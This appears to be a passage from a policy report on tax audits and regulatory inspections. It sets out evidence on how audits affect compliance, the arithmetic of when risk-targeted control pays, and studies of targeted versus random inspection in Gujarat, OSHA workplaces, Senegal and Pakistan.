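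### Audits by post and in person

All these programmes chose people at random. Ordinary audits select people for a reason, and those people may react differently. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, studied about 380,000 self-employed Americans, of whom over 3,000 had a face-to-face audit of their 2014 return and almost 14,000 had one by post. Because these audits were not random, they reweighted the unaudited people to resemble the audited ones on more than 200 variables, including the IRS's own risk score.

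The effect depended on whether the audit was face-to-face or postal, and on when it began. When a face-to-face audit started before the person had filed the next year's return, reported tax rose by an average of 42% (about $2,500) over the following two years. When a postal audit started equally early, reported tax fell by 3% ($71) in the first year and 6% ($127) in the second. But postal audits that began after the person had filed the next return raised the tax reported on the return after that by 26%. Audits of returns from 2010 to 2013 gave similar results.

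The fall is real enough to need an explanation, but a dislike of official letters can't explain it, because the later letters had the opposite effect. Beer and colleagues also ruled out differences in the tax issues that early and late audits examined. They suspect a psychological cause but leave the question open. The fall came mainly from people who reported either no taxable income or more than $70,000.

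These averages aren't evidence that honest people took offence either, since they combine people whom auditors cleared with people they corrected. In a survey that Beer and colleagues cite, most people who had been audited by post said they had not been audited. Someone who doesn't realise they were audited is unlikely to feel accused, though they may well conclude that the IRS doesn't check very hard. A postal audit is much narrower than one in person and costs the agency $564 on average, compared with $6,418.

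Two other studies of ordinary audits do separate taxpayers by the audit's result. According to Kasper and Alm, a 2020 study by Beer and his co-authors found that self-employed Americans reported less income after an audit that produced no extra tax. In Italy, *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers* reports only that such taxpayers did not become more compliant. Neither group is a good sample of honest taxpayers, because something about their returns had already attracted attention.

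### Threatening people who already pay

Some members of the Protestant church in Bavaria pay more church tax than they owe, so unlike most taxpayers, they could become less generous after an audit. Members owe a local church tax of between 5 and 100 euros a year, depending on income, and the church encourages them to pay more. It has the legal right to check their incomes against state tax records but had never used it, so anyone who paid did so without being forced.

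Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2016), in *Extrinsic and intrinsic motivations for tax compliance*, used this tax to test whether enforcement crowds out willing payment. They had the church's payment records and official income records, so they knew what each person owed and had paid. About 20% had been paying at least the full amount. The rest had underpaid, and most of them had paid nothing.

In 2012, the church randomly assigned almost 40,000 people to receive different versions of its annual tax letter. One version said that nobody would check the incomes people declared, while others said that the church would check 10%, 20% or 50% of members. In the 2014 version of the paper, Dwenger and colleagues report that the threat of checks strongly affected people who had been evading the tax, but that its effects on those who had been giving more than they owed were small and statistically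 insignificant. In the published version, they conclude that there was no crowding out.

This is the most direct field evidence on the question, and it suggests that an authority can announce random checks on everyone without losing much goodwill. It doesn't show how people react to an actual audit, since most of the people studied only read a letter. The letter also gave fairness as the reason for the checks and didn't accuse anyone in particular. So little money was at stake that even people who disliked the threat may not have bothered to respond.

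### Did the audit hurt people or teach them something?

If cleared taxpayers do sometimes report less after an audit, there are two main explanations. The audit may have insulted honest people, who then became less scrupulous. Or it may have taught evaders that auditors miss a lot and seldom come back. These explanations call for conflicting remedies. The tax office should audit people less, or more politely, if audits insult them, but more thoroughly if audits reveal its weaknesses to evaders.

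If people cleared by an audit report less income the next year, that doesn't show that honest taxpayers comply less, because the cleared group can include evaders the auditor missed. Suppose an office audits 100 people who all report the same income, of whom 60 are honest and 40 are evaders. It catches 30 of the evaders and clears the other 70 people. If the 10 undetected evaders each report 14% less the next year, the average income reported by the cleared group falls by 2%. The average would fall by the same amount if those evaders changed nothing and the 60 honest people each reported about 2.3% less.

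The belief that an auditor won't soon return is known as the bomb-crater effect, after First World War soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they thought a second shell was unlikely to land in the same place. A taxpayer who thinks this way will see the year after an audit as a safe time to cheat. Students in laboratory experiments often behave like this, but Løyland and colleagues cite an experiment with real taxpayers that found no effect. Advani and colleagues found none in British tax records either, even among people whose returns were correct.

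Kasper and Alm tried to distinguish between the explanations in a laboratory, where they could see who was cheating. In each of 28 rounds, their 333 participants received an income, decided how much to declare, and paid 25% tax on the declared amount. Random audits uncovered between 30% and 100% of any hidden income, and participants knew the chance of an audit and how much it would uncover.

Kasper and Alm estimate that an audit that uncovered nothing would lower compliance in the next round by about 5 percentage points, while one that uncovered everything would raise it by about 4. The fall came mainly from the more compliant half of participants, who declared 91% of their income on average. The effect of an audit did not last beyond the next round. The odds were on the screen, so participants had nothing to learn from an audit about how weak the auditors were, but getting away with evasion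 may have made the risk feel smaller.

The experiment also shows how easily one could mistake an ordinary decline in compliance for resentment at being audited. Among the 26 participants who declared everything in the first round and were then audited, compliance fell by 21% in the next round. Among the 49 who declared everything and were not audited, it fell by 24%. Kasper and Alm found no sign that audits discouraged honest people from complying, though very few participants stayed honest for more than a round or two. Participants also knew that audits were random, so being audited gave them little reason to take offense.

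The timing of the change slightly favours the learning explanation. In a summary of the British study, Gemmell notes that for some taxpayers the change was clearest once the auditor had reached a verdict. An evader cannot find out what the auditor missed until then, whereas an honest person might feel insulted as soon as the first letter arrives. But resentment could also peak at the end, when an honest person discovers that months of paperwork were for nothing.

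The most useful data for separating the two explanations would be a record of what people owed that didn't depend on the auditor, as in the church-tax study. If bank records later showed which of the cleared returns had been honest, researchers could see whether the honest filers or the undetected evaders went on to report less. A second random audit of the same people would be almost as useful, but British auditors have re-audited too few people for Advani and colleagues to try this.

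A tax office could also vary the audits themselves. It could tell half of the people it selects at random that it chose them purely by chance, which should make the audit less insulting without changing what the auditor finds. Separately, it could make some audits more thorough, which should keep evaders from learning that they can escape detection but might annoy honest people more. Asking people before and after the audit how fair they think the office is, and how likely they think another audit is, would help show which belief had changed.

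On current evidence, learning seems the likelier cause of any fall in compliance, mainly because the studies that come closest to identifying honest people find no loss of motivation. But one of those studies tested a threat sent by letter and the other used a small laboratory sample, and neither put honest people through a long, unpleasant audit.

### Do risk scores pick the people who respond least?

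Christiansen's results suggest that auditing the least compliant people may be the wrong choice if the aim is to change behaviour. Christiansen used audits from 2006 to 2012 to train one model to find deliberate evaders and another to find people who make honest mistakes, then tested both on audits from 2014 to 2017. When later tax payments were included, auditing people likely to make honest mistakes raised 87% more revenue than the usual focus on the least compliant.

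This is a problem for risk-targeted scrutiny, because the better a score is at finding opportunists, the more audits go to people who will pay what the auditor finds and then keep evading. But a tax office that aimed to raise the most revenue would have to move auditors away from evaders and towards people who are trying to comply. Christiansen warns that taxpayers may think this unfair and become less willing to pay. The shift might also encourage more evasion among people who have never been audited, which a comparison of audited people's payments would not show.

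In Norway, by contrast, the people with the highest risk scores changed their behavior the most. In 2014, the tax administration used its new risk score to audit about 6,500 people above a cutoff. Løyland and colleagues found that people just above the cutoff claimed about 21,000 kroner less in deductions over the next three years than those just below it. *How Do Firms Respond to Risk-based Tax Audits?* (Harju, Kotakorpi and colleagues, 2024) found that firms in Finland reported persistently higher profits after a risk-based audit.

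The studies' results may differ because a high score means different things in different populations. Many of the Norwegians with high scores may have misunderstood the rules on deductions, and an audit could correct that misunderstanding. They also had more to correct. For each krone that auditors disallowed, Løyland and colleagues found no significant difference in later behaviour between people with high and low scores. A self-employed Dane who deliberately hides cash already knows the rules, and an audit gives them no reason to stop unless they expect another.

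Christiansen suggests sending people who make honest mistakes a letter or email that explains the error, which would be much cheaper than an audit and less likely to offend. Auditors would then have more time for deliberate evaders, who may need repeated audits if a single one doesn't change their behavior.

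## How accurate must a risk signal be before targeting pays?

Controlling only the people who look risky pays if it raises the total given by the opportunists among them by more than it lowers the total given by the reciprocators. With the middle minimum in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, a signal would have to flag opportunists about 3.4 times as often as reciprocators before targeting beat trusting everyone. The signal would have to be far more accurate if control were weaker, but could be much less accurate if control were stronger. These results are this report's own calculations from Falk and Kosfeld's published averages, as their experiment did not test targeting.

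### The break-even rule

Suppose a principal can impose a minimum on some agents and leave the rest free. Let p be the share of agents who are opportunists, and g the number of extra points each gives under control. Let q be the share who are reciprocators, and l the number of fewer points each gives under control. Everyone else gives the same either way and can be left out of the calculation.

The principal controls only the agents whom some signal flags, such as those whose risk score is above a cut-off. The signal flags a fraction s of the opportunists and a fraction f of the reciprocators. A perfect signal would have s = 1 and f = 0, while a coin toss would have both at 0.5. Compared with trusting everyone, the average gift then changes by

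(s × p × g) − (f × q × l)

Targeting beats trusting everyone when this is positive, which means that

s / f > (q × l) / (p × g)

The left side measures how well the signal separates the two types. The right side, the break-even ratio, depends only on the population and on how people react to control. It combines the number of reciprocators per opportunist (q/p) with the loss from each mistake relative to the gain from each success (l/g). If opportunists were half as common and nothing else changed, the break-even ratio would double, and the signal would have to separate the types twice as well.

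Other fields use the same reasoning. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) treats choosing a tax return to audit as the same kind of yes-or-no decision as diagnosing cancer or searching luggage for explosives. It calls s the true-positive probability and f the false-positive probability.

### Two signals and a minimum of 10

When the minimum was 10 points, 25% of Falk and Kosfeld's agents gave an average of 9.2 points more under control, and 57% gave an average of 13.6 points less. If we count the first group as opportunists and the second as reciprocators, the break-even ratio is (0.57 × 13.6) / (0.25 × 9.2), or about 3.4.

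Among 100 such agents, 25 are opportunists and 57 are reciprocators. A fairly good signal, with s = 0.8 and f = 0.2, flags 20 of the opportunists, who together give 184 more points. It also flags about 11 reciprocators, who together give 155 fewer. The average gift rises by about 0.3 points per agent, and the principal, who receives double the gift, earns about 0.6 points more per agent.

A worse signal, with s = 0.6 and f = 0.3, flags 15 opportunists and about 17 reciprocators. The flagged opportunists give 138 more points in total, but the flagged reciprocators give 233 fewer, so the average gift falls by about 0.9 points. This signal is much better than chance, flagging opportunists at twice the rate of reciprocators, but a principal who used it would do worse than one who trusted everyone.

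The better signal gains only 0.3 points, just over 1% of the average free gift of 23 points in this treatment. Even a perfect signal would add just 2.3 points, because a minimum of 10 slightly raises gifts among the quarter of agents who respond well to it.

### Controlling everyone instead

If the principal controls everyone, the average gift changes by (p × g) − (q × l). Targeting does better than this when the goodwill it preserves is worth more than the opportunists it misses:

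(1 − s) / (1 − f) < (q × l) / (p × g)

The left side is now the share of opportunists the signal misses divided by the share of reciprocators it spares. This is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, for the better signal and 0.4/0.7, or 0.57, for the worse one. Both are far below 3.4, so targeting with either signal is better than controlling everyone, which would lose 5.5 points per agent.

For any signal that flags opportunists more often than reciprocators, the left side is below 1. If the break-even ratio is above 1, targeting with even a poor signal of this kind beats controlling everyone, so it pays if it also beats trusting everyone. If the ratio is below 1, targeting with any such signal beats trusting everyone, so it pays if it also beats controlling everyone. A principal who doesn't know whether the ratio is above or below 1 can't tell how accurate the signal must be.

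### Weaker and stronger control

The same calculation gives a break-even ratio of about 13 for the lowest minimum and about 1.2 for the highest. Amounts in the table are approximate points per agent, and the last two columns show the change from trusting everyone.

| Minimum | Gain if all opportunists are controlled | Loss if all reciprocators are controlled | Break-even ratio | Signal with s = 0.8, f = 0.2 | Signal with s = 0.6, f = 0.3 |
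|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 14.0 | 13 | −1.9 | −3.5 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 3.4 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| 20 | 6.5 | 7.8 | 1.2 | +3.6 | +1.6 |

A minimum of 5 is almost useless against opportunists, so the points gained by catching one offset very few wrongly flagged reciprocators. Even a signal that caught every opportunist would lose points overall if it also flagged more than about 8% of reciprocators. With a minimum of 20, a signal that caught 80% of opportunists could flag up to two-thirds of reciprocators and still break even.

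Raising the minimum from 10 to 20 nearly triples the gain from opportunists, while the loss from reciprocators stays about the same. Because correctly targeting an opportunist is worth more, effective control needs a less accurate signal.

This counts against controlling suspicious people only lightly, though that might seem a kind compromise. A light restriction may cause nearly as much resentment as a strict one while achieving much less, in which case only a very accurate signal could justify it. However, the figures for the highest minimum may understate resentment, since agents had less room to cut their gifts.

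### If hidden costs are smaller

When Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the experiment, control usually did about as well as trust, or better, so the break-even ratio was around 1 or below. The next table shows the effect of smaller hidden costs by reducing the loss per reciprocator while keeping the minimum of 10 and all the other numbers the same. Each result is again the change in points per agent compared with trusting everyone.

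| Loss per reciprocator | Break-even ratio | Control everyone | Signal with s = 0.8, f = 0.2 | Signal with s = 0.6, f = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6 (original) | 3.4 | −5.5 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| 6.8 | 1.7 | −1.6 | +1.1 | +0.2 |
| 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 | +1.0 |

If reciprocators withdraw half as much, targeting with the worse signal does better than trusting everyone. But if they withdraw only 2 points each, it does worse than controlling everyone, because it misses 40% of the opportunists and the reciprocators it spares would have withdrawn little under control. Smaller withdrawals therefore make targeting easier to justify over trust but harder to justify over uniform control.

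Targeting has the largest advantage over both trusting everyone and controlling everyone when the ratio is close to 1, because those two policies then do about equally well and any information about which agents are trustworthy is an improvement. If the repetitions are more typical than the original, the ratio in laboratory conditions is fairly close to 1.

The break-even ratio for tax audits may be below one. In the Norwegian audits of deductions that Hebous and colleagues studied, about 1.8 people had their claims accepted for each person whose claim was rejected. Those with rejected claims deducted 2,876 kroner less the next year. If those with accepted claims had deducted 1,500 kroner more, the most the margins of error allow, the break-even ratio would be about 0.9. On the central estimates, it is close to zero. This comparison is rough because not everyone with a rejected claim is an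 opportunist, but it suggests that protecting goodwill is a weaker reason to target audits of this kind than the shortage of auditors.

### Where to set the cut-off

A risk score's s and f depend on the cut-off the principal chooses. A lower cut-off catches more opportunists but also flags more reciprocators. In a breast cancer screening example from Swets and colleagues, following up every woman whose estimated chance of cancer exceeds 5% finds 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the cut-off to 2% raises those figures to 95 and 50.

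The strict threshold has the same accuracy as the better signal above, so it would gain 0.3 points per agent under a minimum of 10, while the lenient threshold would lose 1.7. Moving from strict to lenient flags another 15% of opportunists and another 30% of reciprocators, a ratio of 0.5. The move is worthwhile only if the break-even ratio is below 0.5, and none of Falk and Kosfeld's minimums has a break-even ratio that low.

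The principal should therefore keep lowering the cut-off only while the additional people it flags pass the break-even test on their own. The average over everyone flagged can pass even when flagging the last few does more harm than good. Medical researchers use an equivalent rule. *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* places the best cut-off on a test of liver stiffness where the slope of the curve relating s to f equals the ratio of harm to benefit times the odds that a patient doesn't have the condition.

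A popular shortcut is to choose the cut-off with the largest difference between s and f, known as Youden's index. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* argues that this imposes a particular ratio between the costs of the two errors, whether or not the decision maker agrees with it. Using the shortcut here means assuming a break-even ratio of exactly 1. That would do little harm with a minimum of 20, but it would flag far too many people with a minimum of 5.

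### Can a principal find a signal this good?

There is some evidence that ordinary records can identify the people whom control would discourage. Herz and Zihlmann (2025), in *Adverse effects of control*, hired 693 online workers to record details from pictures of lacrosse matches. The workers could skip a picture by calling it unreadable. After a first batch of 20 pictures without control, Herz and Zihlmann told about half the workers that they would lose their pay for the second batch if they called more than 8 of its 20 pictures unreadable.

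This rule reduced correct work by 8.7% among workers who had spent longer than the median on the first batch. It had no significant effect on the output of those who had spent less time. An employer who had recorded these times could have exempted the diligent half and avoided most of the damage.

Other signs were less useful. Output fell by 9.6% among workers who had looked at the instructions again during the first batch, and by 4.2% among those who had not. It fell by 8.9% among people who played or followed lacrosse and by 4.7% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

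The experiment doesn't show that targeting would have been worthwhile, because the control was deliberately easy to evade. A lazy worker could call every picture readable and type in nonsense. When control gains nothing from opportunists, g is zero and no signal is accurate enough to justify targeting.

It also shows how a principal could badly underestimate l. Under the rule, workers wrongly skipped fewer pictures but made 16.8% more errors in the ones they transcribed, so an employer who counted only skips would have thought the rule was working. Correct answers fell by 20.5% on the hardest third of the pictures but barely fell on the easiest. If the hard cases are more valuable, the true loss is larger than a count of output suggests.

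In *Reactions to (the absence of) control and workplace arrangements*, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) had 440 students play a similar game for ten rounds, some in a laboratory and some online. Age and sex did not predict how agents reacted to control, and field of study barely did, so the facts an authority can most easily collect may be of little use for targeting.

An agent's past reactions to control may not reliably predict later ones either. Only 10% of agents in the laboratory and 6% online gave less under control in every round, although 28% and 17% did so in most rounds. If the same person resents control in one round but not the next, even a complete record can't perfectly predict their reaction. But about half of the agents gave the least they could at every level of control in most rounds, so opportunists may be easier to recognise from their records than reciprocators.

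### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the signal stays as accurate after people learn about it. If opportunists can imitate trustworthy agents, s falls and the calculation overstates the benefit of targeting. Under a minimum of 10, the better signal breaks even once s drops from 0.8 to 0.67, which would happen if just one in six of the opportunists it used to flag learned to evade it.

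It also assumes that people the signal doesn't flag behave as they would if the principal trusted everyone. For opportunists, this assumption probably also makes targeting look better than it is. In the game, most opportunists give almost nothing when they aren't controlled, so they can't do much worse, but a taxpayer who discovers that nobody will check may start to cheat.

For reciprocators, the error could be in either direction. Those who are left alone when others are controlled may be especially pleased and give more. But Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer find signs that agents reward a principal for choosing not to control them, and they cite similar evidence from an experiment by Burdin and colleagues. When no minimum was imposed in that experiment, agents gave more if the principal had made the choice than if an uninvolved third party had. When a minimum was imposed, they gave about the same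 whoever had made the choice.

Agents spared by a formula may feel they have nobody to thank, and so may give less in return. The better signal's gain would disappear if each spared reciprocator gave just 0.6 points less than under general trust.

A flagged agent may also react differently from the experiment's subjects, who did not think the principal had picked them out. If people resent control more when it singles them out, l is higher and targeting again looks better than it is. Targeting with the better signal would still be worthwhile if l rose from 13.6 points to about 16, but no higher. If the milder reactions in the repetitions are closer to the truth, targeting looks worse than it is, and a less accurate signal would be enough.

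Control is free in the game, whereas a real inspection takes staff time. If the better signal also flagged a fifth of the agents who don't react to control, the principal would control 35 of every 100 agents, and a cost above about 1.6 points per inspection would cancel the gain. Leaving out this cost makes targeting look better than it should relative to trust, but it flatters uniform control even more, because uniform control requires inspecting all 100 agents.

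## Does targeted inspection find more violations than random inspection?

Targeted inspection usually finds more serious violations than the same number of random inspections, and in an Indian study of factory pollution it seems to have prevented more of them too. How well it works depends on whom the authority targets, since the worst offenders aren't always the people whose behaviour an inspection changes. An authority that makes only targeted inspections also has little idea how many violations it has missed among the people it thinks are safe.

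### Finding, recovering and preventing

An inspection can uncover a violation, recover money or prevent later violations, and the best target for one goal may be a bad target for another. In this example with invented numbers, a tax office has time for one more audit and is considering three taxpayers.

| Taxpayer | Chance of finding an underpayment | Average tax recovered | Average extra tax paid over the next five years |
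|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual evader | 90% | $3,000 | $0 |
| Company with a doubtful deduction | 30% | $5,000 | $500 |
| Trader who misunderstands the rules | 60% | $1,000 | $6,000 |

An office should audit the evader if it wants to find the most violations, the company if it wants the most money now, and the trader if it wants the most tax over five years. The table leaves out the effect on other people, who behave better because they fear being audited next. This effect is hard to measure but could matter more than any of the columns.

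Studies of targeting differ in which of these outcomes they measure, so their results can seem to conflict when they don't.

### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes the most informative experiment, which took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on 960 plants in sectors with a high potential to pollute. Half kept their usual inspections. The other half, chosen at random, also received visits from new inspection teams, which roughly doubled their inspections. Each team got a randomly drawn list of plants every morning.

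The regulator's officers could still inspect any plant they chose. The officials who decided on penalties didn't know which plants were getting the extra visits, so they had no reason to treat those plants differently. Independent surveyors, mostly from university engineering departments, measured pollution at the end. The figures in the table come from Duflo and colleagues' 2014 version of the paper.

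| | Usual inspections only | Usual plus random inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections per plant per year | 1.40 | 3.24 |
| Plants inspected less than once a year | 44% | 8% |
| Plants found above 5 times a legal limit in the first year | 33 | 35 |
| Plants found above 10 times a legal limit in the first year | 12 | 10 |
| Survey readings within the legal limit | 61% | about 65% |

At these rates, the random visits added about 880 inspections a year. Inspectors found roughly twice as many plants above the limit as in the comparison group, but only two more plants above five times the limit, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The random inspections therefore uncovered many violations, but mostly mild ones.

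The regulator seldom imposes costly penalties for mild violations. It mostly keeps its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant by cutting off its water and electricity, for plants at five times the limit or more. A plant slightly over the limit is more likely to get a letter. The number of these letters more than doubled, but the number of closures and other costly penalties hardly changed.

Compliance rose by only 3.6 percentage points, which might be due to chance, and the improvement came mostly from plants that were already close to the limit. The programme would have looked like a great success by the number of inspections or citations, but average air and water pollution did not fall significantly.

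The weak result could reflect poor targeting, but it could also be that some managers didn't notice the extra inspections and so weren't deterred by them. The regulator never announced them, and when surveyors asked plants how often inspectors had come, the answers reflected less than half of the true increase.

### Why chosen inspections cut more pollution

The experiment added inspections and took away the regulator's choice of where to send them. No group of plants received extra inspections that the regulator had chosen, so Duflo and colleagues needed a model to estimate what such inspections would have achieved.

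In the model, the owner of a plant can reduce pollution by running equipment that costs money to maintain. The owner does so if

N × D > c

where N is the number of inspections the owner expects in a year, D is how much running the equipment lowers the expected penalties from each inspection, and c is the yearly cost of running it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the equipment costs $5,000 a year to run and halves a plant's pollution. A plant at eight times the limit would fall to four times, avoiding the harshest penalties. That might save the owner $3,000 per inspection, so two inspections a year would make the equipment worth running. A plant at 1.6 times the limit would fall to 0.8 times, which might save only $500 per inspection, so persuading its owner would take more than ten inspections a year. The resulting reduction in pollution would also be only a fifth as large as the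 first plant's.

Duflo and colleagues fitted the model to the Gujarat data and found that the regulator concentrates its inspections on the plants it expects to be dirtiest. Those plants may receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants receive fewer than one. The model implies that these targeted inspections reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would.

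This is surprising, because the regulator knows very little about who pollutes. In their supplement, Duflo and colleagues take the differences in pollution that a plant's region and audit status don't explain, and split them into a part the regulator can observe and a part it can't. A plant one standard deviation dirtier on the observable part pollutes about 12% more, while a plant one standard deviation dirtier on the hidden part pollutes about 2.4 times as much. The observable part accounts for less than 2% of the variance.

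The regulator's information about which plants are violating is weak, but it has some value. In the year after the experiment, comparison plants where the surveyors had measured more than five times the limit received about 0.67 more inspections than otherwise similar plants within the limit, compared with an average of 1.4 inspections. The surveyors had not given the regulator their readings, so its officers must have relied on something else, perhaps complaints or their knowledge of local plants.

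Part of the advantage may also come from concentrating inspections on fewer plants. If an owner must expect several inspections before running the equipment is worthwhile, ten inspections at one plant can persuade its owner to run it even when spreading them across ten plants would persuade no one. An authority could gain something even by choosing the plants at random, as long as their owners knew they would be inspected more often.

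However, the regulator probably missed many of the worst polluters. At plants that received no extra scrutiny, about 7% of the surveyors' readings were more than five times the limit. The surveyors took around five readings per plant, so probably well over 7% of plants had at least one reading that high. In the experiment's first year, the regulator had found such a reading at just under 7% of the comparison plants. The random teams found few of the plants the regulator had missed, perhaps because inspectors don't take pollution samples on every visit.

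The simulations in the supplement suggest that a regulator with better information should spread its inspections more widely. If the regulator can observe only 15% of the variation in pollution, its best policy is to concentrate on the few plants with the most extreme signals. At 60%, even a moderately bad signal is worth acting on, so it does better to inspect a wider range of plants.

The factor of three is a model estimate that depends on plant owners weighing costs against penalties roughly as the model assumes. About 880 random inspections found hardly any additional extreme polluters, which supports the same conclusion without relying on the model.

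### Where should safety inspectors go?

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules in much of the United States, combined targeting with random selection from 1999 to 2014. Each year it used a survey of hazardous industries to list the roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates, followed by a second list of about 7,000. Most local offices couldn't visit every workplace on a list, so software randomly chose which ones they would inspect.

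Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used this lottery to measure the effect of inspections. They found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (defined as those that keep somebody off work) over the next five years, a 9% drop.

The true effect may be smaller. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a review by Arnold Ventures, which helped fund the research, reports that the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance found 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection over four years. This result narrowly missed statistical significance. The analysis didn't adjust for the 24% of comparison workplaces that OSHA later inspected anyway, which would make inspections look less effective than they are. An inspection cost OSHA $3,400 on average, so the agency spent about $1,400 or $4,250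 per serious injury prevented, depending on the estimate.

Johnson and colleagues then asked whether OSHA could have chosen better workplaces to inspect. Its lists relied on past injuries, but a workplace with many past injuries may just have had an unusually bad year. Suppose a warehouse usually has four injuries a year but had 12 when shelving collapsed, a foundry has eight every year, and a packing plant has seven, mostly because a machine lacks a guard. OSHA's rule would select the warehouse. A rule based on predicted injuries would select the foundry, and one based on the predicted effect of an inspection would select the packing plant, because a visit could get the guard fitted.

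According to Johnson and colleagues, OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had targeted the workplaces where a visit was likely to prevent the most. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, they estimate that this could have meant up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade. Targeting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well.

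Hindsight could have inflated these results, so in their online appendix Johnson and colleagues trained the models only on the lists from 2001 to 2006 and applied them to those from 2007 to 2010. The benefits were similar. In that test, targeting by predicted injuries did at least as well as targeting by the predicted effect of an inspection. This is encouraging for agencies that can forecast harm but have never assigned inspections by lottery, which would let them estimate the effects.

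The workplaces in the lottery all had high reported injury rates, averaging 12.8 per 100 full-time workers on the first list and 7.0 on the second, compared with 2.3 across private workplaces. The study therefore doesn't compare targeted inspections with inspections of American workplaces in general, and it provides little evidence about dangerous workplaces that never reached either list.

The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) argues that targeting by injury rate sends inspectors to many firms that comply fully, and misses others whose injury rates are low because they report inaccurately or because a hazard hasn't yet hurt anyone. As a precaution, OSHA checked a random sample of the injury reports against employers' own logs, and each year it added some workplaces to its target list because they had reported very few injuries or hadn't answered the survey.

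### Inspectors against an algorithm in Senegal

Nobody has tested the better inspection lists for OSHA by sending inspectors to the workplaces the models would have chosen. Senegal's tax administration did use an algorithm to select audits, with poor results. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which tax inspectors chose half of the country's annual audit programme and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. The algorithm used a transparent formula rather than machine learning.

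Audits selected by the algorithm detected 47% less evasion than those selected by inspectors and were less cost-effective. They were also 17 percentage points less likely to take place. The algorithm did not reduce corruption either, although one hope for algorithms is that they stop officials from choosing firms for corrupt reasons.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Bachas and colleagues reported a 47% shortfall in detected evasion in the version of the paper that the World Bank checked in January 2026, but 89% in another version. For that check, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, reran the code and reproduced every result in the main text, which confirms the calculations but not the explanation for the results.

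Bachas and colleagues attribute the result to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data. An inspector may know that a shop reporting few sales is always full of customers, but a formula can't use that fact if it isn't in the records. They estimate that even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

The missing audits could account for some of the gap. If, say, inspectors carried out 80% of the audits they had chosen and 63% of those the algorithm had chosen, this difference would reduce the evasion detected in the algorithm's cases by about a fifth, assuming the audits were otherwise equally productive. Inspectors might also have put less effort into cases they had not chosen. The experiment would then partly measure how officials react to an algorithm rather than how well it selects firms.

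Both halves of the Senegalese programme used risk-targeted scrutiny, so the experiment isn't evidence that random audits would have done better. It does suggest that an authority shouldn't assume a risk score will improve on the judgement of experienced staff, especially where its records are limited.

Algorithms can do better at other tasks in the same country. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, found that an algorithm outperformed Senegalese officials at valuing property for tax, which they attribute to the officials' limited knowledge rather than to collusion with owners. The contrast may arise because much of what makes a house valuable is visible and easy to record, whereas a firm that evades tax tries to keep the relevant facts out of the records.

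### Choosing audits for their later effect

*Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning* (Lacoste and Farooq, 2026) suggests that a tax office can lose money by targeting audits at the wrong outcome. The study used Pakistan's income tax returns and drew on years when the tax authority assigned audits completely at random. Lacoste and Farooq trained machine-learning models to predict how much an audit of each taxpayer would recover immediately, how it would change their later tax payments, and how much it would cost.

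Lacoste and Farooq then applied the models to years outside the training data and compared the selections with what the authority had actually done when it targeted some or all of its audits. The real programme lost almost 173,000 rupees ($1,700) per audit after costs. They estimate that their best rule would have gained 285,000 rupees ($2,800) per audit.

Choosing audits for immediate recovery did worse than choosing them for their effect on later payments. This fits Christiansen's Danish finding that auditing people who make honest mistakes can raise more in the long run than auditing deliberate evaders. In both countries, a score that accurately identified the largest current debts could have sent auditors to people whose audits would raise less over time.

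The Pakistani gain, like the American one, is a projection, and the Senegalese case is a reason to be careful with projections. A model can predict what an audit would yield if inspectors carried it out as usual, but not whether they will. The estimates also assume that taxpayers' behaviour stays the same, although opportunists may change what they report once they learn what the authority is looking for.

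### What random inspections add

Random inspections can show how many violations there are among people the authority thinks are safe, which targeted inspections can't do because they rarely reach those people. The IRS's random research audits serve this purpose. If the agency had audited only suspicious returns in 1988, it couldn't have estimated that about 40% of all households had underpaid.

A reliable estimate takes more than a few audits. In the example from the start of the report, auditing the 40 highest scores leaves 960 returns, of which 80, or about 8%, belong to opportunists who have cheated. Ten random audits of these returns would have a 42% chance of finding no cheating. In a much larger population with the same rate of cheating, the office could use 300 random audits to estimate the rate to within about three percentage points. If 300 random audits found no cheating, the office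 could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 1%.

A random sample can give some returns a higher chance of selection than others. Suppose an office randomly audits one in ten returns with middling risk scores and one in a hundred with low scores. If it counts each middling return it audits as ten and each low-scoring one as a hundred, its estimate of total violations will be unbiased, or right on average. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. It lets an office audit risky returns more often and still learn about the whole population, but it fails if some returns have no chance of an audit, because weighting can't account for a group that never appears in the sample. A random floor prevents this by giving every return at least a small chance of an audit.

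Random inspections also provide data for retraining the risk score. Suppose a score ranks restaurants as risky and builders as safe, so auditors visit only restaurants. Each year they record violations by restaurants and none by builders. A model trained on these records will keep ranking restaurants as risky, even if most restaurants have started to comply and most builders to cheat. The random audits behind the IRS's DIF score avoid this problem because they cover every kind of filer, but the data go out of date unless the agency keeps collecting them.

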